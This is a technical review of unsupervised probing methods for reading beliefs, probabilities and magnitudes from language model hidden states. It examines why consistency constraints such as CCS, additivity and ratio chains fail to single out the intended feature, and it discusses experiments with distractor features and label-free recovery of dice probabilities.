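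It might seem better to build the constraint into the probe. A softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, would do this:

$$p(o_j) = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} e^{s_m}} .$$

If the probe normalizes its scores across the options, every possible set of scores sums to one, so the constraint can't guide the search. The constraint is informative only if the probe scores each option separately, so that the scores could fail to sum to one.

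### Overlapping partitions

Option counting fails when the same event belongs to partitions of different sizes. A partition is a set of exclusive options that covers every possibility. For a die roll, one partition is {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, and another is {1,2,3,4} and {5,6}. Counting options gives {5,6} a probability of 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second, but an event can have only one probability.

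Whether the loss registers this contradiction depends on the prompt. If the model reads only "The die lands on 5 or 6", the hidden state is the same for both partitions, and so is the probe's output. No value can then equal both 1/3 and 1/2, and option counting is impossible. If the prompt also lists the alternatives, the hidden states differ and the probe can count them. The researcher then needs an additional penalty,

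$$\left[p_A(\{5,6\}) - p_B(\{5,6\})\right]^2 ,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two partitions. For option counting, it equals $(1/3-1/2)^2 \approx 0.028$. This is small compared with the 0.2 for the best constant, so it may need extra weight in the total loss to have much effect.

Hänni's sentences about the heights of buildings would provide many such overlaps. "Between 200 and 300 metres" can be one of three broad ranges, or the sum of "between 200 and 250" and "between 250 and 300". A probe that counts options would give the same range different probabilities depending on how finely the researcher divided the rest of the scale.

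Even these two partitions of the die don't determine the probabilities. If $x$ is the probability of {5,6}, then {1,2,3,4} must have probability $1-x$, and the probabilities of {1,2} and {3,4} must add up to $1-x$. But $x$ can be any value from 0 to 1, and $1-x$ can be split between {1,2} and {3,4} in any way.

### Every coherent assignment passes

Adding more partitions reduces this freedom only up to a point. Give the six faces any weights $q_1,\dots,q_6$ that are not negative and sum to one, and let the probability of an event $A$ be

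$$p(A) = \sum_{i\in A} q_i .$$

This satisfies the additivity constraints on every partition of the die, because each face contributes exactly once to the total. Five of the six weights remain free. The table shows three possible sets of weights.

| Weights for faces 1 to 6 | {5,6} | {1,2,3,4} | Loss on any partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 each | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.1 for faces 1 to 5, 0.5 for face 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
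| 1 for face 3, 0 for the rest | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the prompt describes a fair die, only the first row is correct, but the loss does not distinguish it from the others because additivity tests only whether a set of probabilities is coherent. Any weighted average of coherent assignments is also coherent, so the solutions form a continuous range.

For yes-no questions, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Discussion: Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, report a proof that every possible way of sorting questions into yes and no has a probe with zero CCS loss. The probe outputs 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the other. The proof allows the probe to be any function of the input, so it doesn't show that a linear probe could compute each of these sortings.

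That restriction is the best reason to think the method could still work, because a linear probe has to use one direction for all questions. To pass the test on new questions about dice, buildings and elections, this direction must give coherent numbers for all of them, and a model's hidden states may contain few directions that do. Experiments are needed to show whether one of those few gives correct probabilities, and whether the search tends to select it. The later work on dice described below tests the first question, and experiments with rival features bear on the second.

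Schouten and Bloem found that several directions can pass in a case with four options. They wrote four versions of statements about which country a city is in, with the right or wrong country and with or without a negation, and looked for directions along which the four centred hidden states cancel. The first three directions tracked whether the statement was true, whether it would be true without the negation, and whether it contained a negation. Each property holds for exactly two of the four versions, so all three cancel equally well.

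Another objection is that the constraint could reject the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that even very capable models have mostly coherent probabilities, because calculating them for a large set of connected claims takes an impractical amount of computation. This is a good reason not to require coherence across everything a model knows, but a much weaker one for a single die, where the calculation is trivial. Still, if a model's internal estimates for {5,6} and {1,2,3,4} added up to 1.1, a perfectly additive probe would have to be reading something else or correcting the estimates as it read them.

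### Additive magnitudes

Masses, lengths and costs are also additive. The mass of a shopping basket is the sum of the masses of its contents, which suggests training a probe $f$ to satisfy

$$f(A \text{ and } B) = f(A) + f(B)$$

for pairs of items that don't overlap. Here "and" joins two items in one basket rather than two claims.

Without a fixed total, a probe that always outputs zero satisfies this constraint, and the constraint doesn't determine the unit or sign of the outputs. Requiring the outputs to have a set variance rules out the zero probe. One known mass then determines the unit and sign, provided that the probe's outputs represent mass.

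But it may have found another additive quantity. Suppose that a bag of rice weighs 1 kg and costs $2, while a piece of cheese weighs 0.5 kg and costs $6. Together they weigh 1.5 kg and cost $8. Now take twice the mass plus the cost:

| | Mass | Cost | 2 × mass + cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Cheese | 0.5 | 6 | 7 |
| Both | 1.5 | 8 | 11 |

The last column is additive, like the other two, and so is $\alpha \times \text{mass} + \beta \times \text{cost}$ for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The number of items is also additive. It is the counterpart of option counting, since a probe can find it by counting nouns.

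One known value isn't enough to separate mass from cost. If the researcher requires the probe to output 1 for the rice, then $\alpha + 2\beta = 1$, which both mass alone and half the cost satisfy. Adding the cheese, with a known mass of 0.5, gives $0.5\alpha + 6\beta = 0.5$, and the only solution to both equations is $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. In general, the researcher needs at least as many known items as there are additive quantities that the probe can read. The method therefore still needs some labels, though possibly far fewer than ordinary probing.

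Hänni raises the same difficulty with a physics example. Quantities such as energy and momentum stay constant as a closed system changes, so a researcher could search a model trained on physics for features that do the same. He asks whether the search would return energy and momentum or linear combinations of them. Any linear combination of conserved quantities is also conserved, so the constraint doesn't favor the familiar ones. At best, it identifies the set of directions that the conserved quantities span.

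Linear probes for written numbers usually read log-magnitudes, which are not additive. A probe with output $\ell$ can still use the constraint if the researcher converts the output back first:

$$2^{\ell(A \text{ and } B)} = 2^{\ell(A)} + 2^{\ell(B)} .$$

Adding a constant to $\ell$ multiplies all three terms by the same factor, so the equation doesn't determine the unit. But stretching $\ell$ by a factor $s$ replaces each mass $m$ by $m^s$, which breaks the equation unless $s=1$. For two items of equal mass, the equation would require $2^s = 2$. The constraint therefore rules out the scale error that would turn a ratio of 3 into a ratio of 9. If the probe measures mass rather than cost or a mixture, additivity is enough to recover mass ratios without labels.

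### Chains of ratios

Ratios have a consistency rule of their own. If $a$ is twice $b$ and $b$ is three times $c$, then $a$ is six times $c$. With $r(a,b)$ for a probe's estimate of the log-ratio, the rule is

$$r(a,c) = r(a,b) + r(b,c) .$$

This looks demanding, since a probe that made unrelated errors on different pairs would violate it. However, it holds whenever $r$ is a difference between two values of any function $g$:

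$$r(a,b) = g(a) - g(b) ,$$

because $g(b)$ cancels from the chain. The converse is also true. Choose any reference item $c$ and define $g(a) = r(a,c)$. The rule then gives $r(a,b) = g(a) - g(b)$. Chain consistency therefore establishes that a probe compares items on some scale, but says nothing about which scale. Raw values, birth years and positions in the alphabet all pass. So does zero.

The number of digits is the most worrying alternative for written numbers. On 2, 20 and 200 it behaves exactly like the base-10 logarithm:

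| Pair | True log-ratio (base 10) | Difference in number of digits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 and 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90 and 20 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 10 and 9 | 0.05 | 1 |

Only someone who knows the true ratios can see the difference, which appears in the last two rows. The digit counts are consistent in every row. Knowing that the ratio of 20 to 2 is 10 would fix the scale but would not expose the error.

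The chain consistency rule has no effect on one common probe design. The subtraction method of Yuchi and colleagues estimates a log-ratio as $w\cdot(h_a-h_b)$, which is a difference between two readings for any weights $w$, so chain consistency holds before any training. The rule has some effect on a probe at the last token of a prompt. If the hidden state contains separate features of the two numbers, the probe's output has the form $f(a)+g(b)$, and the rule forces $g$ to be the negative of $f$ but does not constrain $f$.

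Comparing pairs with the same ratio gives more information. Doubling a number should always change the output by the same amount. Digit count fails this test because it stays the same from 4 to 8 but increases from 6 to 12. A researcher who can double written numbers already knows their values and could have used labels. But a researcher can double an object's weight without knowing it, since two identical bags of rice weigh twice as much as one. Two bags also cost twice as much, so even this test can't distinguish mass from price.

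## Other features that pass the same consistency tests

A search for an additive quantity can return price when the researcher wanted mass, and a search for truth can likewise return some other feature. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any set of answers to yes-no questions can achieve as low a CCS loss as the true answers. They then added other features to prompts and found that probes trained without labels often detected those features instead of truth.

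### The proof for yes-no questions

Let $h$ be any rule that gives each question $q_i$ a 1 for yes or a 0 for no. It could be the correct answer, or whether the question starts with "What", or the result of a coin toss. Define a probe by

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1-h(q_i).$$

Its CCS loss, the consistency term plus the confidence term, is

$$\left[h(q_i) + (1-h(q_i)) - 1\right]^2 + \min\{h(q_i),\,1-h(q_i)\}^2 = 0 ,$$

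because one of $h(q_i)$ and $1-h(q_i)$ is always zero. The probe's averaged answer is $h(q_i)$ itself. For 100 questions there are $2^{100}$ such rules, and only one of them gets every answer right.

A second theorem covers real probes, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that a probe outputs 0.8 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No". Subtracting both outputs from 1 gives 0.2 and 0.7, which reverses the answer. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, so the consistency loss is 0.01 either way. The original confidence loss would fall from 0.09 to 0.04, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this bias by using

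$$\min\{p(x_i^+),\ p(x_i^-),\ 1-p(x_i^+),\ 1-p(x_i^-)\}^2 ,$$

which is 0.04 in both cases. Since the answers to any chosen questions can be reversed like this, every probe has an equally good counterpart for every possible set of answers.

The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training would find them. To work on new questions, a linear probe must also use a feature that the hidden states contain. Several features may qualify, and the loss gives no reason to expect training to select the one that represents the true answers.

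### The same proof with more options

The argument extends to questions with $k$ options. For any rule that picks exactly one option per question, such as "pick the first option" or "pick the longest option", a probe that outputs 1 for that option and 0 for the others has zero loss, because its outputs sum to one. There are $k^N$ such rules for $N$ questions. With 100 questions, that is about $10^{30}$ rules for two options and about $10^{60}$ for four.

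For probabilities, mixtures of rules are a bigger worry. Suppose a probe puts 0.7 on the correct option and 0.3 on whichever option comes first. Its outputs always sum to one and look like sensible uncertainty, but the 0.3 reflects only position. The confidence loss would penalise this mixture, but a search for probabilities cannot use that loss.

Constraints that connect compound statements to their parts can exclude "pick the first option", because that rule gives the same statement different values depending on the list, but they can't exclude the opinions of a coherent character. If Alice believes $P$ and rejects $Q$, a probe for her opinions satisfies every constraint by outputting 1 for "$P$ and not $Q$" and 0 for the other three combinations.

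### Finding "Banana" instead of the sentiment

In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews, each followed by a claim that the sentiment was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the contrast pairs and "Shed" in the other half. They fitted three kinds of label-free probe to the hidden states: CCS, PCA on the difference between the two states in each pair, and k-means, which sorts those differences into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

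All three methods identified the sentiment well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced accuracy on sentiment to chance (50%). PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. The CCS probes split into two groups, and many probes identified the inserted word 100% of the time.

A probe can pass the consistency test by combining the inserted word with the claimed sentiment. A probe for "Banana" alone would fail, because both texts in a pair end in the same word. It would output 1 for both, and its consistency loss would be 1. The table gives the outputs of the combined probe and of a correct one, for the "positive" text and then the "negative" text.

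| Review | Inserted word | Correct probe | Inserted-word probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Positive | Shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Negative | Banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Negative | Shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes' outputs sum to one in every row. Normalisation removes neither feature, because each probe outputs 1 for half of the "positive" texts and half of the "negative" ones. A linear probe can't build the last column from separate directions for the two words, so the hidden states must already contain the combination. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) describes this mechanism and notes that earlier work had observed such combined features in language models. The correct probe also needs a combination of two things, the review's sentiment and the claimed sentiment, so the two features have the same form.

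The label-free probes didn't always find the inserted word instead of the right answer. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, PCA and k-means still mostly found the right answer in Chinchilla. The inserted word also had less effect on the results for T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model. In T5-11B, the same model without instruction tuning, label-free probes were near chance on topics. Logistic regression with labels solved the task, so the information was there but evidently not prominent enough for the label-free probes to find.

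### Finding Alice's opinion

"Banana" is unlikely to be added to a real dataset by accident, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more realistic prompt. It told the model that Alice is an expert whose answers everyone copies, and that she thinks the review is positive (or negative, at random). In Chinchilla and T5-11B, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment after a single mention of her opinion. In T5-FLAN-XXL, this took several repetitions. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not represent anyone's opinion, since checking whether the word attributed to Alice matches the claimed answer would give the same result.

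In a subtler version, Alice never states an opinion about the text in question. The prompt shows her identifying topics correctly, except that she refuses to say "company" because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would give for texts about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA, k-means and the probes on T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate throughout.

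Laurito and colleagues reran these tests on newer models. They could not reproduce the effect of Alice's unstated opinion in any of three models. The other two effects appeared in Mistral-7B, although few CCS probes there predicted Alice's stated opinion and most fell to chance. The table shows accuracy on the true sentiment before and after their proposed correction.

| Distraction | Method | Usual normalisation | Normalisation within clusters | Logistic regression with labels |
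|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Inserted word | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The correction averages the two hidden states in each pair, clusters these averages, and normalises each cluster separately. If a cluster contains only "Banana" pairs, the inserted-word feature is the same for all its "positive" texts, so subtracting their average removes it. The sentiment remains because the cluster includes both positive and negative reviews.

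Subtracting each cluster's average could remove the quantity itself when that quantity is a scalar. Prompts about numbers might well cluster by digit count, and the subtraction would then remove most of the log-magnitude.

### Sensitivity to instructions

The remaining prompts had no planted feature. Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and sometimes began the prompt with instructions to read each question literally and avoid myths. These instructions made the label-free probes on Chinchilla more accurate, whether or not they mentioned a "Professor Smith". The researchers argue that a probe for truth shouldn't depend on such instructions.

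The instructions probably made the right answers more prominent, rather than changing what the model knew or considered. Laurito and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on a similar dataset with three prompts. Logistic regression with labels scored 0.81 under all three, so the right answers were equally easy to read each time. Yet the instructions raised the accuracy of PCA from 0.66 to 0.79 and that of CCS from 0.66 to 0.73 or 0.76, depending on the version.

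### Could the list of candidates be short?

Burns defends CCS by arguing that a linear probe is likely to find few features other than truth that pass its consistency tests. Truth should help a model predict text, useful features often have a simple linear form, and few simple features also satisfy rules such as negation. Burns therefore expected a search to return perhaps two to eight candidates, and thought that even a thousand would be manageable.

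The features that pass these tests might include both the model's own view and its representation of what people believe. Burns suggested telling them apart with questions that are too hard for people. On those questions, a feature for human opinion should be near 50–50, while a feature for the model's own view should strongly favor one answer.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features pass the consistency tests. They argue that representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and that each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth. This is plausible, but their experiments don't establish it, because they introduced the competing features themselves. When they looked for the beliefs of other groups in a dataset of political claims, they got only inconsistent probes with low accuracy.

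For a given dataset, Schouten and Bloem's method returns many directions at once, each with a score for how well the paired states cancel, so a researcher can see whether one direction stands out. In LLaMA-2-7B, CCS was 99% accurate on statements about cities, with almost no variation between random starts. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points. Schouten and Bloem found that CCS was unreliable on the datasets that failed to isolate a single feature.

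Burns's argument also requires the target to be among the features that pass the consistency tests. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a label-free method that doesn't use probes. When the target was a deliberately arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing. This was expected, since nothing in the task indicated that preference.

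### Adding paraphrases and a few labels

If negation leaves too many candidates, further constraints might remove some. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, tried this in 2023 with a method called VINC-S. It finds the direction $w$ of length one that maximises

$$w^\top\left(\alpha A_{\text{conf}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{cons}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}\right)w ,$$

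where the four matrices reward different properties:

- $A_{\text{conf}}$ rewards large variation between statements.
- $A_{\text{inv}}$ rewards similar outputs for paraphrases of one statement.
- $A_{\text{cons}}$ rewards opposite outputs for a statement and its negation.
- $A_{\text{sup}}$ rewards a large gap between the average true statement and the average false one, using some labelled examples.

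The solution is an eigenvector, so it doesn't depend on a random start.

Variation and negation alone, in equal parts, give the PCA method described above. For two outputs $A$ and $B$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B) ,$$

so a direction along which the differences vary a lot tends to be one along which the two outputs move in opposite ways. This affects another of the critics' arguments. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agree more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would, and concluded that the consistency requirement does little, since PCA ignores it. But PCA on differences includes a version of that requirement, so the agreement is weak evidence against it.

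EleutherAI tested VINC-S on 12 models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard ones with Bob. The score is the chance that a probe gives a true statement a higher output than a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over all layers, the best settings scored 0.648, compared with 0.630 for using only the labels and 0.611 for the PCA method.

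This gain is very small, and picking the best of many settings would produce some gain by chance. The best settings all left out the negation term, which hurt results on average across layers, while paraphrases helped slightly at most. EleutherAI itself considers the experiments largely unsuccessful. Paraphrases could not have excluded every rival feature, because Alice's opinion of a claim stays the same however someone words it.

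### Testing consistency after training

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, leave the CCS loss as it is and add checks on the trained probe. They pair a safe statement, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", with a harmful one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead", and add "Yes" or "No" to each. Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $\bar p^+$ and $\bar p^-$ those for the harmful one. Their contradiction index is

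$$\text{CI} = p^+\bar p^+ + p^-\bar p^- ,$$

which is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. A second measure, polar consistency, is near zero when accepting one statement matches rejecting the other:

$$\text{PC} = \tfrac12\left[(p^+-\bar p^-)^2 + (p^--\bar p^+)^2\right]\cdot\operatorname{sign}(p^+-\bar p^+)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\bar p^--p^-).$$

They applied this to 16 models and used a control that replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, switching between two sets of real statement pairs changed PC by 0.030 and CI by 0.073 on average. Replacing "not" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322. The probes therefore respond to negation. The presence of "not" alone couldn't separate safe from harmful statements, because the word appeared in about half of each group.

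The method was not meant to make probes more accurate, and the underlying CCS probes often failed. They separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the larger models' layers and 1.6% of the smaller models' layers. The new measures also can't identify which feature a successful probe has found. In the researchers' examples, a probe that consistently ranks safe statements above harmful ones has a PC of 0.001 and a CI of 0.17, and one that consistently ranks harmful statements higher has a PC of 0.003 and a CI of 0.20. A probe that tracks pleasant wording could also score well on these measures.

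In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran broader tests, using datasets in which another feature is more prominent than truth, the training set is unbalanced, or some questions have no well-defined answer. No technique did reliably well on any of these datasets, including techniques that learn from labels on easy questions. Combining techniques helped only partly. Unbalanced data also matter for probabilities, because most of the events of interest may be unlikely.

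### Sanity checks for a scalar

Farquhar and colleagues recommend changing the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter and scoring the probe against the planted feature as well as the truth. They also report results from every random start, whereas Burns and colleagues reported only the one with the lowest loss. Reporting only one start would hide cases where half of the probes find one feature and half find another.

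For a scalar, the equivalent is to hold the quantity fixed and vary everything else. Suppose the target is the probability of drawing a red ball from a bag where 30% of the balls are red.

| What changes | Versions with the same probability |
|---|---|
| Prompt length | With or without a sentence about what the bag is made of |
| Digit count | 3 red and 7 blue balls, or 300 red and 700 blue |
| Wording | "The ball is red", or "You draw a red ball" |
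| Option order | "Red or blue", or "blue or red" |
| Irrelevant number | The bag has the label 12, or the label 95 |
| Stated opinion | Alice puts the chance at 10%, or at 90% |

For magnitudes, a change of unit can vary the digit count, as with 5 kg and 5,000 g. Every quantity should appear in every version, so that the irrelevant features carry no information about it. If $f(q,v)$ is the probe's output for quantity $q$ in version $v$, the share of its variation that comes from irrelevant changes is

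$$\frac{\operatorname{E}_q\left[\operatorname{Var}_v f(q,v)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}_{q,v} f(q,v)} .$$

For example, a probe might output 0.2 and 0.4 for two versions of an event with probability 0.2, and 0.6 and 0.8 for two versions of an event with probability 0.8. The variance within each event is 0.01 and the total variance is 0.05, so 20% of the variation is irrelevant. A probe with a low share of irrelevant variation could still be tracking another quantity that rises and falls with the target, so its outputs also have to match known values on at least a few examples.

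A high share may come from a fault in the probe or from the model's own estimate changing with the wording. Fitting a second probe with labels to the same prompts helps to separate the two cases. If the labelled probe gives stable, accurate values across versions and the label-free probe doesn't, the hidden states contain the quantity and the label-free search has found something else.

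## Recovering dice probabilities without labels

Dice are a convenient test for a label-free probe because researchers can calculate the correct probabilities, withhold them during training and then use them to score the probe. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) did this with complementary events, such as rolling a 5 and rolling any other number. They wanted to know whether a model's hidden states contain more coherent probabilities than its written answers.

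### Written probabilities that don't add up

The experiment grew out of earlier work on written answers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero, including

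$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B).$$

No model was fully coherent, though larger models came closer. The deviations grew with the surplus of plus terms over minus terms, as they do in people. One explanation is that the model's answers are pulled towards one half. If $\theta$ is the model's underlying probability, the average answer is

$$\frac{N}{N+2c}\,\theta + \frac{c}{N+2c} ,$$

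where $N$ is the number of cases the model in effect samples and $c$ is the strength of the pull. With $N=10$ and $c=1$, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.167 and 0.833.

Those two answers still add up to one, because the probabilities of an event and its complement move towards one half by the same amount. A test on complements therefore can't detect the distortion. The answers for three exclusive options would add up to 13/12, or about 1.08.

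For the dice experiment, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths mainly used Gemma-2-9b-instruct, an open model, and asked it for "intuitive" probabilities. Its probabilities for an event and its complement should add up to one, but the sum was off by an average of 0.13 on the training questions and 0.14 on the test questions. A symmetric pull towards one half can't produce this gap, but random variation between answers can.

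### Ten variables and a sign flip

The training set has 1,728 questions about 30 combinations of dice, from one roll of a three-sided die to two rolls of a 17-sided die. Some are about an exact number or total, and others are about whether the total is above or below a threshold. Each question is paired with one about the complementary event. The 480 test questions are paired the same way and cover four new combinations, such as six rolls of a six-sided die. For every question, the researchers took the final layer's hidden state at the last token.

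They then trained a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a hidden state $e$ into ten numbers $z_1,\dots,z_{10}$, known as latent variables, and the decoder tries to reconstruct $e$ from them. The encoder gives each latent variable a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$, and training draws a random value from the corresponding normal distribution. The loss is

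$$-\operatorname{E}\left[\log p(e\mid z)\right] + \beta\sum_{j=1}^{10}\tfrac12\left(\mu_j^2+s_j^2-1-\ln s_j^2\right).$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is a penalty that is zero only if every variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input, in which case the variables carry no information. A variable therefore carries information only if doing so improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths set $\beta$ to 5, which makes the penalty five times the standard one.

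So far, the probability could end up in any of the ten variables or be spread over several. A second training step is meant to put it in the first. The encoder receives the hidden state for an event, the researchers reverse the sign of $z_1$, and the decoder has to predict the hidden state for the complement:

$$(z_1, z_2, \dots, z_{10}) \;\to\; (-z_1, z_2, \dots, z_{10}) \;\to\; \text{hidden state of the complement}.$$

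Another penalty keeps the encoder close to the one learned in the first step, and training alternates between the two steps. "Rolling a 5" and "rolling a number other than 5" share the die, the number of rolls and the number 5, so the other nine variables can stay the same, and $z_1$ has to encode any difference between the two questions.

### Why the first variable can act as log odds

The log odds of an event with probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For the complement, the fraction turns upside down, which reverses the sign:

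$$\ln\frac{1-p}{p} = -\ln\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

The probability of rolling a 5 is 1/6, so its log odds are $\ln(1/5) \approx -1.61$. The log odds of rolling anything else are $+1.61$. Negating the event therefore reverses the sign of its log odds, as the second step requires of $z_1$. Probabilities don't work this way, since the probability of not rolling a 5 is 5/6, not $-1/6$.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths convert $z_1$ to a probability by multiplying it by 5 and applying the sigmoid. A value of $-0.322$ gives $\sigma(-1.61) \approx 0.167$, and $+0.322$ gives 0.833. They point out that $\sigma(5z_1)$ and $\sigma(-5z_1)$ always add up to one. This is true for any number, so the test of the encoder is whether it gives opposite values when it reads the two hidden states separately.

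They also argue that the additive rule comes from the penalty, which centres $z_1$ on zero. But the sign flip must be what makes $z_1$ different, because all ten variables have the same penalty, and after training the other nine had similar rather than opposite values for an event and its complement.

### Results for Gemma

The table gives results on the test questions. Incoherence is the average of $|P(A)+P(\text{not }A)-1|$, and the last column is the mean squared error against the true probabilities.

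| Method | Incoherence | Correlation with truth | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 0.137 | 0.729 | 0.093 |
| Written answers, normalised | 0.002 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from hidden states | 0.038 | 0.733 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-flip step | 0.346 | 0.717 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe with labels | 0.854 | −0.133 | 0.465 |
| Written answers, both events in one prompt, with reasoning | about 0 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

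The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the written ones but no more accurate. Their squared error was slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.12$). A squared error of 0.101 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.32, so an event with a true probability of 0.5 could easily come out as 0.2 or 0.8.

Normalising divides each of the two written answers by their sum, so that they add up to one. The remaining 0.002 is almost exactly 1/480, and the matching figure for the training set is 4/1,728. We would see this if Gemma had given both events a probability of zero in one test pair and four training pairs, because their sum would be zero and the answers could not be divided by it.

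Normalising the probabilities by simple division made them clearly more coherent than recovering them with the autoencoder. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths describe the two sets as statistically indistinguishable in coherence ($p=0.31$), but their confidence intervals do not overlap, running from −0.002 to 0.006 for the normalised probabilities and from 0.031 to 0.045 for the recovered ones. The autoencoder's advantage is that, once trained, it needs only one of the two questions.

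Gemma was most accurate when both events were in one prompt and it could reason before answering. Sharing a prompt makes coherence easier, because the model can subtract its first answer from 1 to get the second. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) therefore treats coherence within one chat as a weaker requirement than coherence across separate chats. But subtraction alone doesn't explain the better accuracy. The reasoning probably helped, although the experiment introduced it and the shared prompt together.

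### Does the text hide a better estimate?

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths conclude that models may lose important information when they put probabilities into words, and that models have a hidden ability to give more accurate probabilities. The coherence results fit the first claim, but the accuracy results don't support the second.

The recovered probabilities correlated more strongly with Gemma's written answers (0.90) than with the true probabilities. This makes sense because Gemma computes its next token from the final-layer hidden state. The autoencoder may largely be recovering the answer Gemma was about to give, with some of the inconsistency smoothed out.

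Hidden states from earlier layers could be more revealing. On the training questions, the layers next to layer 37 in the table have correlations of about 0.9 with the written answers and 0.8 with the truth. Layer 37 seems to be an exception, with 0.798 for the written answers and 0.892 for the truth, but these two values may have been swapped by mistake. If they are correct, they would be the best evidence for a hidden estimate, since the written answers had a correlation of only 0.803 with the truth.

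In Llama-3.1-8B-instruct, the method again improved coherence but not accuracy. Incoherence on the training questions fell from 0.24 to 0.07, while the squared error rose from 0.097 to 0.113, a statistically significant increase. The researchers did not report test-set results for this model.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths also trained an ordinary autoencoder without the sign flip and picked the latent variable with the most opposite values for events and their complements. Even for this variable, the correlation between the two was only −0.31, which explains the high incoherence. Yet its correlation with the true probabilities on the test set was 0.717, barely below the full method's 0.733. Compression alone can evidently produce a variable related to probability. The sign flip mainly makes that variable coherent, and also makes it easier to find.

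### The linear probe that failed

The linear probe was trained with the true log odds as labels. It was nearly perfect on the training questions, but its squared error on the test set was 0.465, while always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25.

The label-free method did better than the probe, but the comparison was unfair. Gemma-2-9b's hidden states have 3,584 entries, and the training set has only 3,456 hidden states, even counting the complements. With more weights than examples, the probe needed a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting, but the fit Zhu, Yan and Griffiths describe has none. They also tried probabilities instead of log odds as the target, again with no penalty, and that probe failed too.

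The incoherence of 0.854 means that the probe's outputs for an event and its complement were usually both near 0 or both near 1. Unrelated outputs of 0 or 1 would have given an average incoherence of 0.5. The probe's errors were therefore mostly shared within a pair, as they would be if its outputs depended more on the unfamiliar dice than on the event.

A fair comparison would use ridge regression, with the penalty chosen by holding out whole combinations of dice. One result does favour the autoencoder. When the researchers used labels to predict the true probability from all ten latent variables, the predictions explained 68% of its variation, equivalent to a correlation of 0.826. The probabilities recovered without labels had the same correlation with the true probability on the training set. So $z_1$ seems to contain nearly all the information about probability that can be read linearly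 from the ten latent variables.

### Could the wording drive the sign flip?

The most obvious difference between "a 5" and "a number other than 5" is the phrase "other than". Because $z_1$ has to encode whatever distinguishes the two questions, its sign could just indicate whether this phrase is present. It would then reverse perfectly within each pair.

A probe that gave every plain question one low value and every "other than" question one high value would also correlate with the true probabilities, because any particular number is usually unlikely and "any other number" is usually likely. Across one question for each face of each die in the training set, plus the complements, the correlation would be about 0.98.

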